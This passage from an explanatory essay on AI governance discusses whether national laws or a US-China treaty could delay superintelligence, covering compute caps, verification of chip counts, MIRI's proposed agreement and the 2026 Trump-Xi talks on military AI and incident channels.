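Specialists disagree about what this means. Capri's prisoner's dilemma implies that China would accelerate no matter what America did. Wang points out that many Chinese companies agree AI needs regulation, and thinks it is unhelpful to turn every safety discussion into one about competition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that proposing a coordinated slowdown is the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials, and suggests smaller tasks such as keeping AI away from terrorists.

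Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would keep advancing AI but reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did. This is the third choice that Roussel and colleagues left out. It needs no trust, so it could continue despite the present hostility. But it leaves the competitive pressure in place, so a government that thought it was about to lose could still abandon its precautions.

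Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. American politicians could be making a similar mistake if they take China's spending on factories and chatbots for a sprint to superintelligence. They could also miss a real sprint, which might begin quietly inside a company such as Alibaba.

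If the United States held back, China would most likely carry on at roughly its present pace. Its companies would still have customers to win, and its government would still have targets for 2030. China is less likely to speed up suddenly while its developers are short of advanced chips. It is also unlikely to pause immediately, because its government has no public policy of slowing down and suspects the motives of those who ask it to.

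When the leader slows down, its lead shrinks even if the follower only carries on as before, so Cruz and Johnson are right about the direction of the effect. But they treat China's choice as fixed, while in the models it depends partly on what the leader offers. In the worked case, the follower refuses to pause when the winner takes everything but joins the pause if the loser keeps 30% of the prize. An American government that wanted China to slow down would therefore have to make second place tolerable and convince Beijing that it would keep its word, and slogans about "global dominance" have the opposite effect.

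## Whether any regulation could prevent superintelligence

China would probably keep developing AI if American developers slowed down. Many people conclude that laws can change who builds superintelligence but not whether someone builds it.

### The original argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that if it was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He expected competition to drive it, because each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

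Vinge's reason supports only part of his conclusion. A ban in one country leaves others free to go ahead. But if every government banned the work and enforced the ban, "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group that escaped notice. Vinge doesn't explain how either would manage it.

Vinge is more convincing about the small steps on the way. A company can move towards superintelligence just by trying to build a better coding assistant than its competitor's. A ban must therefore set a point at which useful products become too dangerous, and stop companies from passing it even though they profit from getting closer. Vinge also expected other routes to superhuman intelligence, such as networks that combine people and computers, which a law about AI models might not cover. He acknowledged that the technology might prove impossible, and that people could still influence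 the conditions in which it arrived.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued.

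The conjecture does little to show that laws are useless. It sets no date, so it is compatible with a law that delays superintelligence by a century. A successful permanent ban would also fall under Bostrom's second exception, so any argument from the conjecture that such a ban must fail already assumes that it will.

More recent writers make the same case from history. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that containing powerful technologies looked impossible but that people had to find a way. President Trump made a short version of the argument on 20 November 2026, when he defended data centres against local opposition. "If it's not this country, there's somebody else outside," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He then announced penalties for American companies that try to build data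 centres abroad, so he evidently thinks one government can control some of what happens abroad.

### Four different claims

"No regulation can prevent superintelligence" could mean any of four things:

1. One state's law cannot stop developers in other countries.
2. One state's law cannot stop its own developers.
3. No set of national laws could delay superintelligence for long.
4. No set of national laws could prevent it for ever.

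**Foreign developers.** American export controls slow Chinese developers but don't stop them, because those developers have enough chips to continue. The claim is therefore largely true of China. It matters much less for most other countries, which have no developer near the frontier.

**Domestic developers.** The claim that no regulation could stop domestic developers is mostly false for now. Frontier training needs large data centres, a great deal of electricity and many specialists, all of which a government can find. In June 2026 a single American export order cut off customers' access to two Anthropic models. To defeat a national ban, companies would have to hide a frontier training run, move it abroad quickly or do it with a few chips. They can't do any of these today, although the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. A ban is more likely to fail because the government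 exempts its own military projects or loses the will to enforce it.

**A long delay.** Suppose the United States and China jointly capped the size of training runs, and that superintelligence would need M times as much compute as the cap with today's methods. If better methods divide that requirement by r every year, the cap works for

log M ÷ log r years.

| Compute needed today, relative to the cap | r = 1.5 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
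|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 11 years | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times | 23 years | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 million times | 34 years | 13 years | 6 years | 3 years |

Rates from 3 to 60 cover the main published estimates. The rate of 1.5 is a guess at what might remain if governments also restricted research on algorithms. Nobody knows M, and an unexpected discovery could suddenly make the cap useless. But the highest rates would probably not last under a cap, because researchers need compute to find and test new methods. If both governments adopted and enforced them, joint laws could plausibly delay superintelligence by years, and perhaps by decades if they also covered research.

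A permanent ban must never fail. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Vinge and Bostrom are most convincing about permanent bans, because knowledge accumulates and chips get cheaper. But most campaigners ask for less. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would end once scientists broadly agreed on safety and the public strongly supported going ahead. Roussel and colleagues report polling by the institute, corroborated by Reuters/Ipsos, in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A delay could satisfy these people even if a permanent ban is impossible.

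### Technologies that states have held back

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected examples of restraint in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. For instance, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. By Vinge's reasoning, another country should have developed a vaccine, but none brought one to market. But most of the deaths were in poor countries, so a company or government had much less to gain from a vaccine than from superintelligence.

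The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because they see the technologies that exist and forget the ones that were never built. This is a fair warning, but a list of abandoned technologies can also mislead, because governments drop many projects that cost too much or don't work. Those cases don't show how governments would treat a technology that worked.

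The table compares four cases with frontier AI. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Pull of advantage | Cost of entry | Ease of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human germline editing | Weak and slow | Low | Hard before a birth | Very few attempts |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hard | Most states abstained, but some cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Very strong | High | Fairly easy | Nine states have them |
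| Nuclear energy | Moderate | High | Very easy | Some states gave it up while others expanded it |
| Frontier AI | Very strong | High, but falling for any given capability | Easy to find data centres, hard to see their use | No joint limit yet |

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited the practice, a few with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But the benefits would take a generation to appear and would give no army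 an advantage in the meantime. He Jiankui also kept his work secret until he chose to reveal it, so the restraint depends on few people wanting to do it. This gives little reason to expect similar restraint with AI, which many companies and governments want.

The history of biological weapons shows more clearly how a ban can fail. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before any treaty required it. More than a hundred countries eventually joined the 1972 convention that bans them, but the convention does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon could give these weapons up because the United States had nuclear ones, which were more reliable, but a country that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable substitute.

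Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. They give a country an enormous advantage, they are expensive to develop, and inspectors can look for the large plants that enrich uranium. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it today. Treaties and inspections helped limit the spread, as did American promises to defend allies that went without. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. North Korea, which is much poorer than China, still got the bomb.

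The nuclear comparison also has a serious limit. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first bomb, to contain a technology that already existed, and it has survived several failures. If the danger is that the first superintelligence escapes human control, a single failure of regulation could be enough to cause it.

A government can shut down a valuable industry at home, but other countries need not follow. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, while China kept building new ones. Germany could get electricity from other sources, which made the choice easier.

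These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever gives them an advantage. But they are much stronger evidence that regulation could delay frontier AI and slow its spread than that it could prevent it permanently, because restraint was most complete where the incentive to build was weakest. AI is also harder to limit than nuclear weapons in one way, because companies can earn billions of dollars from systems just below a legal limit, while there is no such market for nearly finished bombs.

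### What one country can put into law beforehand

A legislature can pass a halt that takes effect only when rivals adopt an equivalent one. Kennedy made a promise of this kind in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The leader loses nothing if its rival refuses a conditional halt, so Johnson's objection to a moratorium doesn't apply. A conditional halt works best if the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

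The law would need to name who decides whether the rival has complied, and let developers restart quickly if the rival cheats. If both countries stop and the follower secretly resumes work at its old pace, a leader that finds out after d months and restarts will have its lead cut from L months to L − d. For example, a country with a six-month lead that takes three months to discover the cheating is still three months ahead. Verification can be imperfect as long as the leader detects cheating in less time than the length of its lead.

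That margin almost disappears once AI does the research. If research moved at ten times the old pace, a follower that cheated would erase a six-month lead in 18 days. Conditional halts are therefore much safer to agree on before research is automated. The follower also worries that the leader will cheat and get even further ahead, so Beijing would want to inspect American companies as well.

Inspectors also need records to check. If large training runs required a licence, officials would know who was training what, and a chip register would show how much computing power each site had. Together these records would limit what a company could hide. For example, 10,000 H200 chips at 40% of full speed perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If their owner reported only a single run of 10²⁴ operations, which would take about three days, inspectors could ask how the chips were used for the other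 27. The Chip Security Act would help to track chips abroad, but a treaty would require the same information about chips inside the United States, because China would want to count them.

Officials would also need the authority to stop a training run. American state laws on frontier models don't give them that power, and the June order against Anthropic restricted access to finished models. A president might try to use emergency powers, but a court could block the attempt. Congress could grant the authority in advance, limit its use to cases where tests produce specified results, and give companies a fast appeal. China would need to change its law too, because its AI rules exempt research and internal use.

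Companies have voluntarily begun some of the groundwork. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported in December that the companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire an outside auditor for model safety by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. A foreign government wouldn't trust auditors the companies had hired, but it might be able to use some of the same methods.

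### A treaty and its verification problem

Researchers at MIRI, including Scher and Abecassis, published a proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so smaller groups pose little danger on their own. Companies could keep using existing AI systems, but the treaty would also ban research that advances superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

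Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much compute as the cap allows, and that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much. The proposal would end frontier development as companies now practise it, years before anyone was sure that superintelligence was close. The cap is low to leave more time before better algorithms make it ineffective, but this also makes it much harder to persuade governments that want AI for their economies to accept the treaty.

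Verification has to start with a nearly complete count of the chips. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 into China in 2024. If a tenth of those ended up at a secret site and were about as fast as an H100, they could reach the cap in two days. The site would draw roughly 20 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary factories and data centres. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because import records would not include the chips made there.

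Registered chips can either train a new model or serve customers with an old one, and inspectors must tell which without reading trade secrets or private messages. Engineers could limit the connections between chips, which makes large training runs harder, or rerun samples of a data centre's work to check whether its records are accurate. No government has yet relied on such methods inside a rival's data centres.

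The research ban would be even harder to verify. A few people with a better algorithm don't need a large building, so enforcement would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. The ban would also restrict academic freedom, and American researchers would probably challenge it in court. But without some limit on research, the compute cap would stop being effective much sooner.

MIRI's researchers think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that governments lack the political will and that new methods could weaken the agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested a more gradual approach to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They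 would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. This would let them test verification before their security depended on it, but the technology might advance too quickly for a gradual approach.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started with narrower subjects than superintelligence. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first talks in New York that September. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect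 national security.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. CBS News reported that they also planned an AI dialogue for November. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the talks, Trump told the summit's leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under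 human control. The report didn't mention joint rules or limits on military AI.

The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails".

| Subject | Who announced it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Both governments | Agreed in May, with first talks in September |
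| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed in September, with details still open in mid-November |
| More cooperation on AI | China's government | A general pledge on 19 November |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent | A spoken account of what the presidents agreed |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | A stated intention, with no details or timetable |
| "Moderate regulations" | Trump | His statement that both leaders want them |

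Bessent's description of the military understanding is ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

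Congress could write the American side of that promise into law without waiting for China. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces. Congress has not passed them, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has since announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Human control over weapons would reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not slow the development of superintelligence.

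The guardrails could eventually prevent superintelligence, depending on what they contain. Trump told reporters that the problem with "super intelligence" was that "it may be too super". He had long said that regulation would help China, so this was a change of tone. It doesn't necessarily contradict his APEC speech, since a deal between two governments would leave him a veto that a global regulator might not. But Bessent said that the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has announced any limit on training, chips or research.

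Xi wants Washington to loosen its chip export controls, and Washington could ask for verified limits on training in return. But more chips in China would give inspectors more to track and make a broken promise more dangerous. For now the United States is tightening the controls, and China has threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the Shenzhen meeting as warm but without a major breakthrough. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even a written definition there of the AI incidents they must report would be more specific than anything they have published so far.
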